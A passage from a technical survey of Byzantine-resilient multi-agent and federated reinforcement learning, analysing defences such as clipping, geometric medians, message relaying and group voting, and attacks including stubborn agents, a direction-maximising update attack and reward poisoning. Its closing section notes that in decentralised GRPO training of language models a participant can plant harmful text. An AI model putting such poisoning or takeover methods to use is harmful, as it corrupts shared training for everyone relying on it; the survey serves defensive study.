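Kandar and Baranwal, in *Taming Byzantine Adversaries in Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep every vector but limit how far each can be from the agent's own. If a neighbour's critic is more than $\tau$ away, the agent treats it as exactly $\tau$ away in the same direction. With $\tau=0.5$, an agent whose own critic is $(0,0)$ treats a received critic of $(3,4)$, which is 5 away, as $(0.3,0.4)$. They developed this method for an actor-critic that learns about one policy while following another, with a single stubborn agent as the attacker, and report that it maintained cooperation in their experiments.

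With a fixed threshold and shrinking learning steps, this rule only delays a takeover. Suppose an honest agent gives the attacker a weight of $1/5$. At $\tau=0.5$, the value in the published algorithm, the attacker can still pull the honest agent by up to 0.1 in every round, while the honest agent's own learning steps keep shrinking. Once the two are within 0.5 of each other, the rule no longer shortens the difference between them, and they converge as they would under plain averaging. To prevent this, $\tau$ would have to shrink along with the learning steps.

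The convergence proof is inconclusive. It uses a theorem from supervised learning and includes a deduction that the temporal-difference error can never be positive. That would mean no outcome was ever better than the critic predicted, which is false for any critic that sometimes underestimates.

### Drone swarms

*Robust Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for UAV Systems* (2023) applies the geometric median to the positions that drones report, rather than to their learned parameters. Malicious drones send false positions, and each honest drone combines the reports before choosing its next action. The algorithm also estimates how many drones are malicious from recent rewards and penalties. Each drone gives more weight to its own observations when that estimate is higher.

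The geometric median suits this problem well, because honest drones all try to report the same truth. A lemma in the paper implies that if at most a fraction $\alpha<\tfrac12$ of the reports are more than $r$ from the true position, the geometric median is within $C_\alpha r$ of it, where

$$C_\alpha=\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}} .$$

For nine drones, three of which send false reports, $C_\alpha$ is about 1.15. If the honest reports are within a metre of the truth, the median is within 1.15 metres, even if the three coordinate. At $\alpha=0.49$ the factor rises to 3.6. The bound would be much weaker for learned critics, because $r$ would have to cover the real differences between honest agents' objectives.

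In a simulation with nine drones and nine landmarks, three drones added large random errors to the positions they sent. The average reward over 5,000 training episodes was −48 with the defence, and between −74 and −121 for three standard learning algorithms without a defence. With five drones, the defended swarm's reward was about −17 when one or two were malicious, the same as with none. When three of the five were malicious, the advantage disappeared, as expected from the limit of one half.

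These results show that the defence is better than no defence, but not that the geometric median is better than other filters, since none of the competing algorithms had any protection. The false positions were also easy to detect because their errors averaged 500 units in the main test. The undefended swarm of five scored higher with three attackers (−59) than with one (−72), which suggests that the averages are quite noisy.

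In the simulations of *Distributed Byzantine-Resilient Learning of Multi-UAV Systems via Filter-Based Centerpoint Aggregation Rules* (2025), drones that combined incoming vectors using the average, the geometric median or the median of each coordinate all lost track of their target. The paper proposes filtering the vectors first and then taking a centerpoint, which is a point chosen so that any flat cut through it leaves at least a fraction $1/(d+1)$ of the $d$-dimensional vectors on each side, counting those on the cut. This method converged faster and tracked the target more closely than the centerpoint alone.

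If fewer than $N/(d+1)$ of the vectors are false, every side of a centerpoint has an honest vector, so the centerpoint is a weighted average of honest vectors. This is the same requirement as Vaidya and Garg's. Four drones are enough to withstand one attacker when they share positions in a plane, but sharing a critic with 40 features would take 42 agents, so a rule that works for locating a target may not work for sharing what agents have learned.

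*Byzantine-resilient UAV swarm federated reinforcement learning for low-altitude economy* (2026) returns to learned parameters but gives up some decentralisation. It proposes combining the drones' model parameters in a hierarchy while they learn online, and reports strong resilience under severe Byzantine attacks in a simulated task where the swarm rounds up a target. A hierarchy can compare many more vectors at once than a drone with a few neighbours can, but whoever combines the parameters at each level must be trustworthy or have a separate defence.

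## Checking messages through shared neighbours

Lee and Panagou developed a defence that checks whether a message arrived as its sender wrote it, rather than evaluating its content as trimming and projection do. Agents send their parameters to their neighbours as usual, then pass on what they have received, so the same message reaches an agent by several routes. The agent uses the message only if enough identical copies arrive. The April 2026 version protects Q-learning. In September, Lee and Panagou extended it to the consensus actor-critic as FRAC-MARL (Fully Resilient Actor-Critic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning). Both versions defend against edge attacks, in which every agent is honest and an attacker alters or deletes some of their messages.

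### Three routes and one forgery

Suppose a network has ten agents. Three are hubs linked to every other agent, and the seven outer agents are linked only to the hubs. An attacker can corrupt one transmission per time step, so $F=1$. After the usual local step, FRAC-MARL works as follows.

1. Each agent sends its critic and reward model, labelled with its own index, to all its neighbours.
2. Each agent forwards the messages it has just received to all its neighbours.
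3. For every other agent $k$, agent $i$ collects the messages labelled $k$, at most one from each neighbour, and finds the most common version.
4. If at least $\tau$ identical copies of that version have arrived, agent $i$ accepts it. Here the threshold $\tau$ is 2.
5. Agent $i$ gives a weight of $1/N$ to each message it has accepted and the remaining weight to its own parameters.

Suppose outer agent $k$ sends the number 0.7 to the three hubs, and each hub forwards it to outer agent $i$. The attacker can change the number on its way to a hub or from a hub to $i$, but either change corrupts only one of the three copies. Agent $i$ still receives two copies of 0.7 and accepts that value. To make $i$ believe that $k$ sent 5, the attacker would need two matching false copies, which takes two corrupted transmissions.

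In other networks, two agents may have fewer than three routes between them, where a route is either a direct link or a path through one shared neighbour. The table shows what can happen at a threshold of 2.

| Routes between $i$ and $k$ | No attack | One corrupted transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither accepts the other | Neither accepts the other |
| 1 | Neither accepts the other | One may accept the other |
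| 2 | Both accept | One may reject the other |
| 3 or more | Both accept | Both accept |

With two routes, the attacker can spoil one of the copies going to $i$, so that $i$ rejects $k$ while $k$ still accepts $i$. With one route, it can add a second copy of $k$'s true message to a transmission from some other neighbour, so that $i$ accepts $k$ while $k$ rejects $i$. One-sided acceptance is harmful even if every accepted number is true, because it unbalances the weights and moves the agents' mean, as one-way message loss and trimming do.

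### The condition on the network

Lee and Panagou therefore require a gap in the number of routes. Let $\mathcal N_j$ be the set of agent $j$'s neighbours and $\mathcal B_i$ the set containing agent $i$ and its neighbours. The number of routes between $i$ and $j$ is then $|\mathcal B_i\cap\mathcal N_j|$. A network is $(r,r')$-redundant, for $r>r'\ge0$, if it meets two conditions:

- Every pair of agents has either at least $r$ routes or at most $r'$.
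- The pairs with at least $r$ routes form a connected network, so information can pass from any agent to any other through a chain of such pairs.

The actor-critic version requires $r>2F$, $r'=r-2F-1$ and a threshold of $\tau=r-F$. For $F=1$ and $r=3$, this gives $r'=0$ and $\tau=2$, so no pair may have one or two routes. These values follow from three counts:

- If a pair has at least $r$ routes, at least $r-F$ true copies survive, so both agents accept.
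- If it has at most $r'$ routes, an agent receives at most $r'+F=r-F-1$ copies, even if the attacker adds true ones, so both agents reject.
- A false message has at most $F$ copies. Since $r>2F$, that is below the threshold.

The Q-learning version uses a threshold of $3F+1$ and requires $(6F+1,0)$-redundancy, but there $F$ is the number of links that the attacker can corrupt in both directions in each round. With one corrupted link, the attacker can give false copies to the agents at both ends in the sending round, and both may forward them to agent $i$. In the relay round, it can send $i$ a third false copy. Agents therefore need four matching copies, and they need seven routes so that four true copies remain if the attacker corrupts three. The attacker can corrupt four transmissions per step, but the fourth goes to the agent at the other end of the link from $i$. FRAC-MARL would need nine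 routes against four corrupted transmissions, because its definition lets the attacker corrupt four copies meant for the same agent.

Limiting the attacker to one transmission per step is quite strict. The three-hub network of ten agents has 24 links, so it carries 96 transmissions per step over the two rounds, and $F=1$ lets the attacker alter about 1 per cent of them. The proof also works under a weaker limit, because an attacker that altered everything one hub forwarded in the relay round would spoil only one of the three copies of each message sent to each receiver.

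### Exact convergence

If no false message is ever accepted and acceptance is always mutual, the attack has no effect on learning. Two agents that accept each other's messages give each other a weight of $1/N$, so both the rows and the columns of the weight matrix sum to one. The agents therefore run the ordinary consensus actor-critic on the network formed by pairs with at least $r$ routes. Lee and Panagou proved that, with probability one, every agent's critic and reward model converge to the attack-free limit if the models are linear, the policies are fixed, the step sizes shrink and the network meets the condition at every step. When the agents also update their policies, the policies converge to a stable point of the same average updates as without an attack. That point may be a poor local optimum, as it may be for the original algorithm.

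The proof supports a stronger claim than the theorem makes. Given the same random draws and the same network, a run of FRAC-MARL under attack produces the same parameters at every step as a run without an attack. This also holds for neural networks, because counting identical copies doesn't depend on the kind of model, although convergence is unproven in that case. The result holds even if the attacker knows everything and changes its tactics at any time, whereas the projection method's theorem requires each Byzantine agent's policy to converge.

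The theorem requires the communication network to be independent of the states, actions and rewards, a condition that appears only in the proof. The theorem therefore does not cover moving robots that can communicate only when they are close together, because their links depend on their positions, which are part of the state.

### Building and checking a network

The hub design works for any $r$. If $r$ agents are hubs, each linked to every other agent, then every pair of agents has at least $r$ routes between them. With $r=2F+1$ and at least $4F+1$ agents, the network is also $(2F+1)$-robust, so it can be used with trimming too.

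Checking whether an existing network meets these conditions is much easier than testing its robustness directly. Let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Each off-diagonal entry of $A^2$ counts the neighbours that two agents share, and adding $A$ includes their direct link, if they have one. The designer computes $A^2+A$, checks that no off-diagonal entry falls in the forbidden gap, and then checks that the pairs with at least $r$ routes form a connected network. For $N$ agents, the work grows as $N^3$. Thirty agents require about 27,000 multiplications, whereas a direct test of robustness would have to consider about 100 trillion pairs of groups.

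The condition does not require hubs, which make a decentralised network rather centralised. For example, thirty agents can form a ring of ten clusters of three, with each agent linked to every other agent in its own cluster and the two adjacent clusters. Agents in the same or adjacent clusters have at least five routes between them, agents two clusters apart have three, and agents further apart have none. The network is (3, 0)-redundant, although each agent has only eight links.

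Both designs are fragile without spare routes. When an outer agent loses its link to one of three hubs, it has only two routes to each other outer agent. The agents still accept one another at a threshold of 2, but a single corrupted transmission can now make acceptance one-sided.

### The cost of relaying

In the Q-learning version, each message contains one number, the table entry for the current state and action. An agent with $d$ neighbours sends $d$ numbers in the sending round and up to $d^2$ in the relay round. Lee and Panagou leave reducing this overhead to future work. In FRAC-MARL, each message contains a whole critic and reward model.

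| Network | Messages sent per step without relaying | With relaying |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, 3 hubs | 48 | 354 |
| 10 agents, 5 hubs | 70 | 600 |
| 30 agents, 3 hubs | 168 | 2,934 |
| 30 agents, ring of clusters | 240 | 2,160 |
| 100 agents, 3 hubs | 588 | 30,864 |

With relaying, the hubs send most of the messages. In the network of 100 agents, each hub sends 9,900 messages per step and each outer agent sends 12. In the ring, every agent sends 72.

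Relaying also exposes private rewards. On a hub network, every agent accepts every other agent's message at weight $1/N$, so all agents hold identical parameters after each consensus step. Figura, Lin and colleagues showed that agents with the same reward model can work out each other's rewards exactly from the next messages. With linear models and one update per message, every agent on a hub network can therefore recover every private reward at every step. The agents could get the same protection more simply by sending their rewards through the same check. Each would then know the team-average reward exactly and could learn from it without exchanging parameters. FRAC-MARL is more useful on networks like the ring, where most pairs of agents never receive each other's messages.

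Digital signatures are an alternative when all the agents are honest. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, describe how a sender can sign each value with a private key so that receivers can confirm who sent it. If signatures also cover the time step, an attacker without the key can delete messages but can't forge them or replay old ones. A receiver then needs only one surviving copy, so a hub network would need $F+1$ hubs instead of $2F+1$. Neither of Lee and Panagou's papers compares redundancy with signatures, though signatures would be a more natural comparison for this threat than trimming.

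### The two simulations

Lee and Panagou tested FRAC-MARL on the task described earlier, in which ten simulated robots form a circle around a landmark. At every step, the simulator assigned each robot a place on the circle to minimise the total distance. Each robot's reward was the negative of its distance from its assigned place, with a minimum of −2. The actors, critics and reward models were neural networks with one hidden layer of 30 units. Lee and Panagou trained each method for 10,000 episodes of 35 steps, with five random seeds.

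The researchers used three hubs for $F=1$ and five for $F=2$, and changed which robots were hubs every 20 episodes. The attacker picked $F$ links next to robot 1 and added a positive offset to the parameters sent over them. The offset grew with the typical size of the parameters, up to a limit of 1.

FRAC-MARL matched the attack-free reward at both $F=1$ and $F=2$, while the trimmed mean, the projection method and the undefended algorithm fell visibly short. The paper shows reward curves but no table of final returns.

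FRAC-MARL's result matches the proof, since no attack within the limit can change its updates. The comparison with the other defences is harder to interpret. Trimming and projection were not run without an attack, so the curves don't separate the harm done by the attacker from the performance normally lost by discarding honest values. The methods also had different amounts of information. With three hubs, an outer robot receives parameters directly from only three others, and trimming leaves it with one or two values for each parameter. Relaying gives the same robot the parameters of all nine others.

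The Q-learning simulation is the one described earlier, with ten robots and six tasks, in which trimming led to the wrong pair for four tasks. The robots had to complete the tasks in order. Robots $i$ and $j$ complete task $x$ with probability $|i-j|/(|i-j|+x)$, so robots 1 and 2 finish the first task half the time, and robots 1 and 10 finish it nine times in ten. Lee and Panagou drew the costs at random between 0 and 50, used a discount factor of 0.9, and gave the network seven hubs, so it had 42 of the 45 possible links. The agents' estimates started between 0 and 50, far below the attacker's false values of 10,000.

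| Task | Best pair | Redundancy check | Trimmed Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 9 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 | 4, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 2, 9 |
| 6 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 9 |

The best pairs come from ordinary QD-learning without an attack. These results agree with the theorem, but the nearly complete network makes this an easy case for relaying.

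### A stubborn agent passes every check

Lee and Panagou call both methods "fully Byzantine-resilient". "Fully" is accurate in the sense that the agents converge to the same limit as they would without an attack, not just to a neighbourhood of it. But both proofs assume that every agent is honest, and they acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model than one with Byzantine agents. The proofs need this assumption because exact convergence is impossible in general when some agents may be Byzantine.

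A stubborn agent can pass the check by sending the same parameters to all its neighbours. They forward the parameters faithfully, so every copy matches. The check confirms that the message came from that agent, but it cannot show whether the agent averaged its parameters with anyone else's.

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta tested the original attack on five fully connected agents, with each honest agent giving all five a weight of $1/5$. That network is (3, 0)-redundant, because every pair has four routes. Under FRAC-MARL with $F=1$, each honest agent would accept all the others and again give each of the five a weight of $1/5$. Its updates would be identical to those of the undefended algorithm, so the attack would succeed in the same way.

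On sparser networks, the check can help a stubborn agent. If an outer agent in the three-hub network of ten agents is stubborn and messages aren't relayed, only the hubs receive its parameters directly. With Metropolis weights and no local learning, the gap between the stubborn agent and the others then halves about every 22 rounds in the long run. With FRAC-MARL, all nine honest agents give the stubborn agent a weight of $1/10$ at every step, and the gap halves in fewer than seven rounds.

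This can turn a correct decision into a wrong one. In the earlier example, honest agents receive 1 for action A and 0 for action B, and a stubborn agent receives the reverse. With ten agents on the three-hub network and a constant step size of 0.05, the honest agents' estimates for B settle at 0.43 at the hubs and 0.37 elsewhere without FRAC-MARL, so they all choose A. With FRAC-MARL, their estimate for B is 0.69, and they all choose B. As the step size shrinks, the attacker comes to determine the honest agents' estimates with or without the defence.

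The Q-learning version has the same problem. Lee and Panagou proved that their method is equivalent to ordinary QD-learning on the network of verified pairs, and Xie and colleagues had already shown that a single adversarial agent can prevent QD-learning from finding the team's optimum on a connected network.

### What relaying can do about dishonest members

Relaying gives some protection against a malicious agent that lies about other agents' messages. Each relay sends a receiver at most one copy of any message, so $H$ Byzantine relays can send it at most $H$ false copies. If attackers can also corrupt $F$ transmissions, a threshold of $F+H+1$ prevents forgery of honest agents' messages. A hub network with $2(F+H)+1$ hubs ensures that enough true copies arrive. For $F=H=1$, that means 5 hubs and a threshold of 3.

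Checking messages through shared neighbours gives less protection against a Byzantine agent that sends different parameters to different neighbours. Khan and Vaidya (2019), in *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model*, call this equivocation. If an outer agent in the three-hub network tries it, the other outer agents all receive the same three copies from the hubs, so they accept the same version or none. A malicious hub, however, can send 0 to one of the other hubs and 10 to the other, then send 0 directly to some outer agents and 10 to the rest. Each outer agent receives two matching copies of the value it was sent directly, so some accept 0 and others accept 10.

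Preventing equivocation lets agents reach exact agreement on less connected networks. In the standard problem with one Byzantine agent, the network must stay connected after any two agents are removed. Khan and Vaidya proved that if every neighbour must receive the same message, the network only has to stay connected after any one agent is removed, provided that each agent has at least two neighbours. But a stubborn agent doesn't equivocate, so preventing equivocation would not stop the takeover.

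A better use of relaying is to check whether an agent has followed the averaging rule. *Secure Consensus with Distributed Detection via Two-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2021) does this for agents that average plain numbers. Each agent forwards the numbers it received, so its neighbours can redo its calculation and compare the result with the number it sends next. An agent that kept sending 1 after receiving two 0s would be caught at once. The method in *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (Yuan and Ishii, 2024) also removes a caught agent's past influence, using running totals of what each neighbour has contributed. Both methods assume that a malicious agent sends the same message to all its neighbours.

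In reinforcement learning, the neighbours don't know the private reward used in an agent's local step, so they can't redo the whole calculation. They may still catch a stubborn agent if rewards have known limits. Suppose ten agents on a hub network all hold a reward model of 0.2 after a consensus step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the step size is 0.01. An honest agent's next message must then lie between 0.198 and 0.208. A stubborn agent that sends 1 would need to have received a reward of 80.2 for its message to be honest.

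The attacker could avoid detection by averaging properly and inventing a reward of 1 at every step. If the honest agents' rewards were all 0, the group would then learn 0.1, which is much closer to 0 than the 1 it would learn after a takeover. This error is hard to avoid because, as Yuan and Ishii note in their 2021 paper, no algorithm can easily detect an agent that starts from a false value and then behaves normally.

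This check is an extrapolation from plain averaging, and neither of Lee and Panagou's papers includes it. It would require honest agents to hold the same average, which a hub could prevent by sending different messages to different neighbours. It would also be much weaker for neural networks that combine many steps into each update, because many sequences of rewards could produce the same message.

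### Joining the check to trimming

Agents could also verify messages first and then trim the verified parameters, because each defence addresses a threat that the other leaves. Verification would remove messages forged on links or by relays, and trimming would limit the influence of an agent that sends harmful parameters under its own name.

Research on plain averaging combines relaying with trimming, and shows that discarding a fixed number of extreme values isn't enough. In an example from Yuan and Ishii's 2022 paper, agent 1 holds 2 and its neighbours, agents 2, 3 and 5, hold 4, 100 and 10. Agent 4 holds 8 and can reach agent 1 only through those three neighbours, each of which relays a value for it. Agent 3 is malicious and reports 100 both as its own value and as agent 4's. If agent 1 discarded only the largest value, one 100 would remain and the average would be 22. Yuan and Ishii's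 rule discards all the largest values that a single agent could have sent or altered, which removes both 100s and gives an average of 6.4.

Their rule keeps honest agents within the range of their initial values and can work on networks too sparse for ordinary trimming. *Asynchronous Approximate Byzantine Consensus* (2024) applies the same rule to Byzantine agents, which may send different values to different neighbours. None of this work includes local learning from private rewards, so a method that combines the rule with reinforcement learning would need its own convergence proof.

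On a hub network, the combination would remove one of trimming's faults, the one-sided listening described earlier. If all agents had the same verified parameters and discarded the same $H$ largest and $H$ smallest values, they would compute the same result. An equivocating hub could still make their results differ, but trimming would keep each parameter within the range of the honest agents' messages for that step.

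Trimming gives up exact convergence. In the earlier example with honest rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 9, it would still give 2 instead of 3, however reliably the messages arrive. FRAC-MARL reaches 3 because it assumes that the agent reporting 9 is honest. A network whose members may be malicious can't make that assumption, so it would have to accept an error of this kind to protect itself against a takeover.

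## When all agents learn the same task

The error that remains after trimming comes from real differences between honest agents' rewards. Those differences vanish if every agent trains on its own copy of one task, as when each car in a fleet learns the same driving skill on its own roads. Each agent could learn the task alone, and communicates only to benefit from the others' experience. The agents' actions don't affect one another's environments, so a malicious agent can do harm only through its messages.

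Suppose five agents follow the same policy and each estimate its average return from 100 episodes. Returns have a standard deviation of 1 across episodes, so each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The agents report 0.98, 1.05, 0.93, 1.04 and 3.00.

| | Same task | Private rewards |
|---|---|---|
| What an honest fifth agent would report | About 1, give or take 0.2 | 3, if its own rewards average 3 |
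| The same after 10,000 episodes | About 1, give or take 0.02 | Still 3 |
| Correct average if the fifth agent is honest | 1 | 1.4 |
| Correct average if it is Byzantine | 1 | 1 |

If all agents learn the same task, the report of 3.00 is almost certainly false, because it is 20 standard errors from the other reports. The other agents can discard it and lose only a little data. If rewards are private, they don't know whether to discard it, and this ambiguity underlies the impossibility results.

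An attacker can still pass off a false value as noise when all agents learn the same task. If it reports 1.2, it looks honest and raises the plain average by 0.04. After 10,000 episodes, it can report only about 1.02 without standing out, which raises the average by 0.004.

Jordan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, use a definition of robust aggregation that expresses this difference. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the agents is Byzantine, the combined vector $\hat x$ must stay close to the honest mean $\bar x$:

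$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat x-\bar x\rVert^2\le \frac{C\alpha}{N^+(N^+-1)}\sum_{i,l\ \text{honest}}\mathbb E\lVert x_i-x_l\rVert^2 ,$$

where $N^+$ is the number of honest agents and $C$ is a constant. Apart from the factor $C\alpha$, the right-hand side is the average squared distance between two honest agents' vectors. In the common task above, that distance is 0.02 after 100 episodes and 0.0002 after 10,000. If four honest agents had private rewards averaging 1, 1, 1 and 3, it would never fall below 2.

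### Coordinators in a shared environment

Some defences rely on a trusted coordinator, a central computer that combines everyone's messages. *Toward Resilient Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Gade and colleagues, 2020) describes a "master agent" that takes a trimmed mean of each parameter its workers send. In a version that needs less communication, each worker sends a single number per step and the master trims those numbers. Both versions converge with probability one. The honest workers aim to maximise some weighted average of their long-term returns, and the weights may be unequal.

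In *Robust Reward-Free Actor-Critic for Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin and Ling, 2024), agents send the gradients of their critics to a controller, so that their rewards stay private. A gradient is the direction in which an agent would change its parameters. Lin and Ling designed an attack that defeats the usual robust rules, then countered it with rules that add a projection step.

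The agents in both designs share an environment. Lin and Ling's agents also have different rewards, so an unusual message may still be honest. Lee and Panagou note that using a coordinator avoids the $r$-robustness condition, which requires a well-connected network, but Figura, Lin and colleagues point out that the 2020 method cannot be used in decentralised learning.

### An attack on the angle

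In federated reinforcement learning, a server usually coordinates agents that are learning the same task. In each round, the server sends its current policy to the agents. Each agent tries the policy in its own environment and sends back an update without sharing its raw experience. The server then combines the updates into a new policy.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that common robust rules don't make this safe. Earlier attacks either pushed each parameter separately or tried to move the combined update as far as possible. A long move can still point in the right direction, so their Normalized attack maximises the change in direction instead. If $u$ is the server's combined update without the attack and $\hat u$ the one with it, the attacker maximises

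$$\left\lVert\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}-\frac{\hat u}{\lVert\hat u\rVert}\right\rVert .$$

The attacker starts from $u/\lVert u\rVert$ and adds $\lambda\Delta$. By default, each entry of $\Delta$ is 1 or −1, with the opposite sign to the matching entry of the agents' average update. The attacker searches for the best $\lambda$, then for the best length for the resulting vector. For example, if the average update is $(3,4)$ and the server uses plain averaging, the starting point is $(0.6,0.8)$ and $\Delta=(-1,-1)$. With $\lambda=1$, the malicious agents send a multiple of $(-0.4,-0.2)$.

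The main target was FedPG-BR, a rule made for federated reinforcement learning. It keeps only updates that agree in direction and size with a median of all the updates, and adds an update that the server computes from its own experience. Fang and colleagues tested it with 30 agents, nine of them malicious. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the reward under FedPG-BR fell from 500 to 101.4, whereas earlier attacks had done little harm. On a lunar landing task, the Normalized attack cut the reward under another rule, which takes the median of each parameter, from 219.3 to −33.3.

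These results are for an attacker that sees every agent's update and knows the server's rule. When the attacker saw only the malicious agents' updates, FedPG-BR still fell to 242.6. A common task makes large manipulations of the updates easy to detect, but an attacker can make small ones in every round, and the errors accumulate in the policy.

### A defence by vote

Fang and colleagues' defence divides the agents into $K$ groups by hashing their ID numbers. Each group trains its own policy, using a robust rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. After training, an agent runs all $K$ policies and takes the action that most of them choose. If actions are continuous, it takes the geometric median of the $K$ proposed actions.

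The guarantee for discrete actions relies on counting votes. In a given state, let $v_x$ be the number of votes for the winning action without an attack, and $v_y$ the number for the runner-up. A malicious agent can corrupt only its own group, which at worst moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The chosen action therefore stays the same if the number of malicious agents is at most

$$\left\lfloor\frac{v_x-v_y-b}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

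where $b$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With five groups, a unanimous vote can withstand two malicious agents, a vote of 4 to 1 can withstand one, and a vote of 3 to 2 can withstand none.

For continuous actions, let $w$ be the largest distance between a group's proposal and the combined action before the attack. If $n'<K/2$ agents are malicious, the combined action moves by at most $2w(K-n')/(K-2n')$. With five groups ($K=5$), this bound is about $2.7w$ for one malicious agent and $6w$ for two.

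Using five groups restored FedPG-BR's CartPole reward to 500 under the Normalized attack. On an inverted pendulum task with malicious agents acting at random, the trimmed mean's reward was 152.7 with one policy and 1,000 with five groups. The defence also worked on CartPole when 40 per cent of the agents were malicious.

The theorem doesn't explain these results. Five groups are guaranteed to withstand at most two malicious agents, but the standard test had nine, enough to put one in every group. To guarantee that a unanimous vote would withstand nine, the server would need 19 groups, which leaves fewer than two agents per group and little shared experience. The robust rules inside the groups must have provided much of the protection, since groups that used plain averaging remained vulnerable. The evidence for the defence at these attack levels is therefore experimental, and it doesn't rule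 out a better attack on the groups.

### Poisoned rewards

Fang and colleagues left out attacks that change an agent's rewards, saying they are often impractical. Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024), in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, consider them easy to carry out. An attacker could buy a device that takes part in federated learning and feed its sensors false signals.

Their attacker can change one agent's rewards only within a fixed budget, and doesn't know how the environment works or what the other agents observe. The compromised agent accepts the server's policy, trains on the false rewards and returns the result. In actor-critic systems, it keeps two critics. It sends the public one to the server, which spreads the attack, and the attacker uses the private one to help choose the false rewards. The server's broadcasts don't overwrite the private critic, so it retains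 what it learned in earlier rounds. The strategic agent described earlier also kept a private critic, but used it to choose its own actions.

Ma and colleagues proved that the damage grows with the square of the permitted change in rewards, so doubling that change can quadruple the damage. Larger learning rates and smaller groups make the system more vulnerable. In tests on six control tasks, the attack consistently reduced performance, and it did more damage than the attacks they compared it with.

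A proof that covers Byzantine agents also covers poisoned rewards, even though Byzantine failures have been described as relatively naive compared with carefully designed attacks. An attack on a method with such a proof can therefore succeed only by breaking one of the proof's assumptions or by causing no more error than the proof allows.

The voting defence also covers this attack in principle, though neither paper tests the combination. One poisoned agent can corrupt only one of five groups, so it cannot change a discrete action that at least four groups agree on. It could change the action when the groups split 3 to 2.

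An earlier version of Ma and colleagues' work, *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), proposes a defence that credits each agent's policy according to its performance. This defence makes sense only when all agents learn the same task, because a policy can score well on one agent's private reward and badly on another's.

Two later papers address other parts of the problem. Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, proved that a server-based method can approach the best policy, not just a local optimum, if fewer than half of the agents are malicious. With $N$ agents, $f$ of them malicious, the experience needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as

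$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{f^2}{N}\Big).$$

With 100 agents, ten attackers double the requirement and 49 multiply it by 25. *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) studies which agents to protect when a defender cannot protect them all. Planning for the attacker's response worked better than choosing agents at random or by standard trial-and-error methods, and it combined well with defences on the server.

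### Policy gradients without a coordinator

DecByzPG, a method from Jordan and colleagues, removes the server. Every agent can message every other agent, and all of them train on identical copies of one task.

1. Each agent tries its current policy in its own environment and estimates the gradient of its expected return.
2. It sends this gradient to all the others.
3. Each agent combines the gradients it receives with a robust rule and updates its policy.
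4. The agents exchange their new policy parameters several times and bring them closer together.

The last step is necessary because a Byzantine agent can send different gradients to different agents, which makes their policies drift apart. Each exchange at least halves the largest distance between the policies of a large group of honest agents, so ten exchanges reduce it about a thousandfold. The group's mean may move, but only by a fixed multiple of the initial distance. This guarantee is weaker than agreement inside the convex hull of the honest vectors, but it does not require the number of agents to grow with the number of parameters. The weaker guarantee is useful here because honest policies differ only through noise and earlier attacks.

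With a trusted server, Jordan and colleagues' method can withstand any fraction of Byzantine agents below one half. DecByzPG, which has no server, can withstand only fractions below one quarter. In a group of 13 agents, the method can therefore withstand six Byzantine agents with a server and three without. Removing the server also increases the number of messages. With a server, each round takes 26 messages, 13 to collect the agents' updates and 13 to return a policy. Without one, a single exchange among all 13 agents takes 156 messages, so sharing gradients once and policies ten times takes 1,716.

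DecByzPG was tested on CartPole and the lunar landing task, with three Byzantine agents out of 13 and ten runs per setting. The attackers acted at random, sent large noise instead of gradients, or chose gradients that would cancel the honest ones in an average. Under all three attacks, DecByzPG performed nearly as well as plain averaging did without an attack. It also learned faster than an honest agent working alone, which is the comparison that matters when all agents learn the same task.

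Joining a group helped in both test tasks, but the theory is less favourable. If a constant fraction of agents is Byzantine, halving the target size of the remaining gradient can multiply the required experience by 16, compared with a factor of eight for the best single-agent method considered. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that agents should join such a group when they need a very precise solution.

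### Language models that share text

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies decentralised training of language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the better ones. In the decentralised version, participants send one another these answers as text instead of sharing parameters. Each participant then scores the answers and updates its own model.

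| Design | What participants send | How one could dominate a plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus actor-critic | Critic and reward-model parameters | Ignore the others and keep sending |
| Federated learning with parameters | Policy parameters, sometimes with a critic | The same, through the server |
| Federated learning with gradients | Policy gradients | Send an oversized gradient |
| DecByzPG | Gradients, then policy parameters | Either method, if averaging replaced the robust rules |
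| Decentralised GRPO | Sampled text | No average to dominate |

If a server averages parameters, a stubborn agent can take over just as it would in a fully connected network. If the server averages gradients instead, the attacker also has to exaggerate its gradient. For example, if nine agents send 0.1, the tenth must send −1.9 to make the average −0.1.

A participant in text-only GRPO gains no influence by ignoring the others, because the participants don't average their model weights. It can instead write text that earns a high reward and contains something harmful. Blagoev and colleagues note that some decentralised designs exchange gradients, and these remain open to the older attacks.

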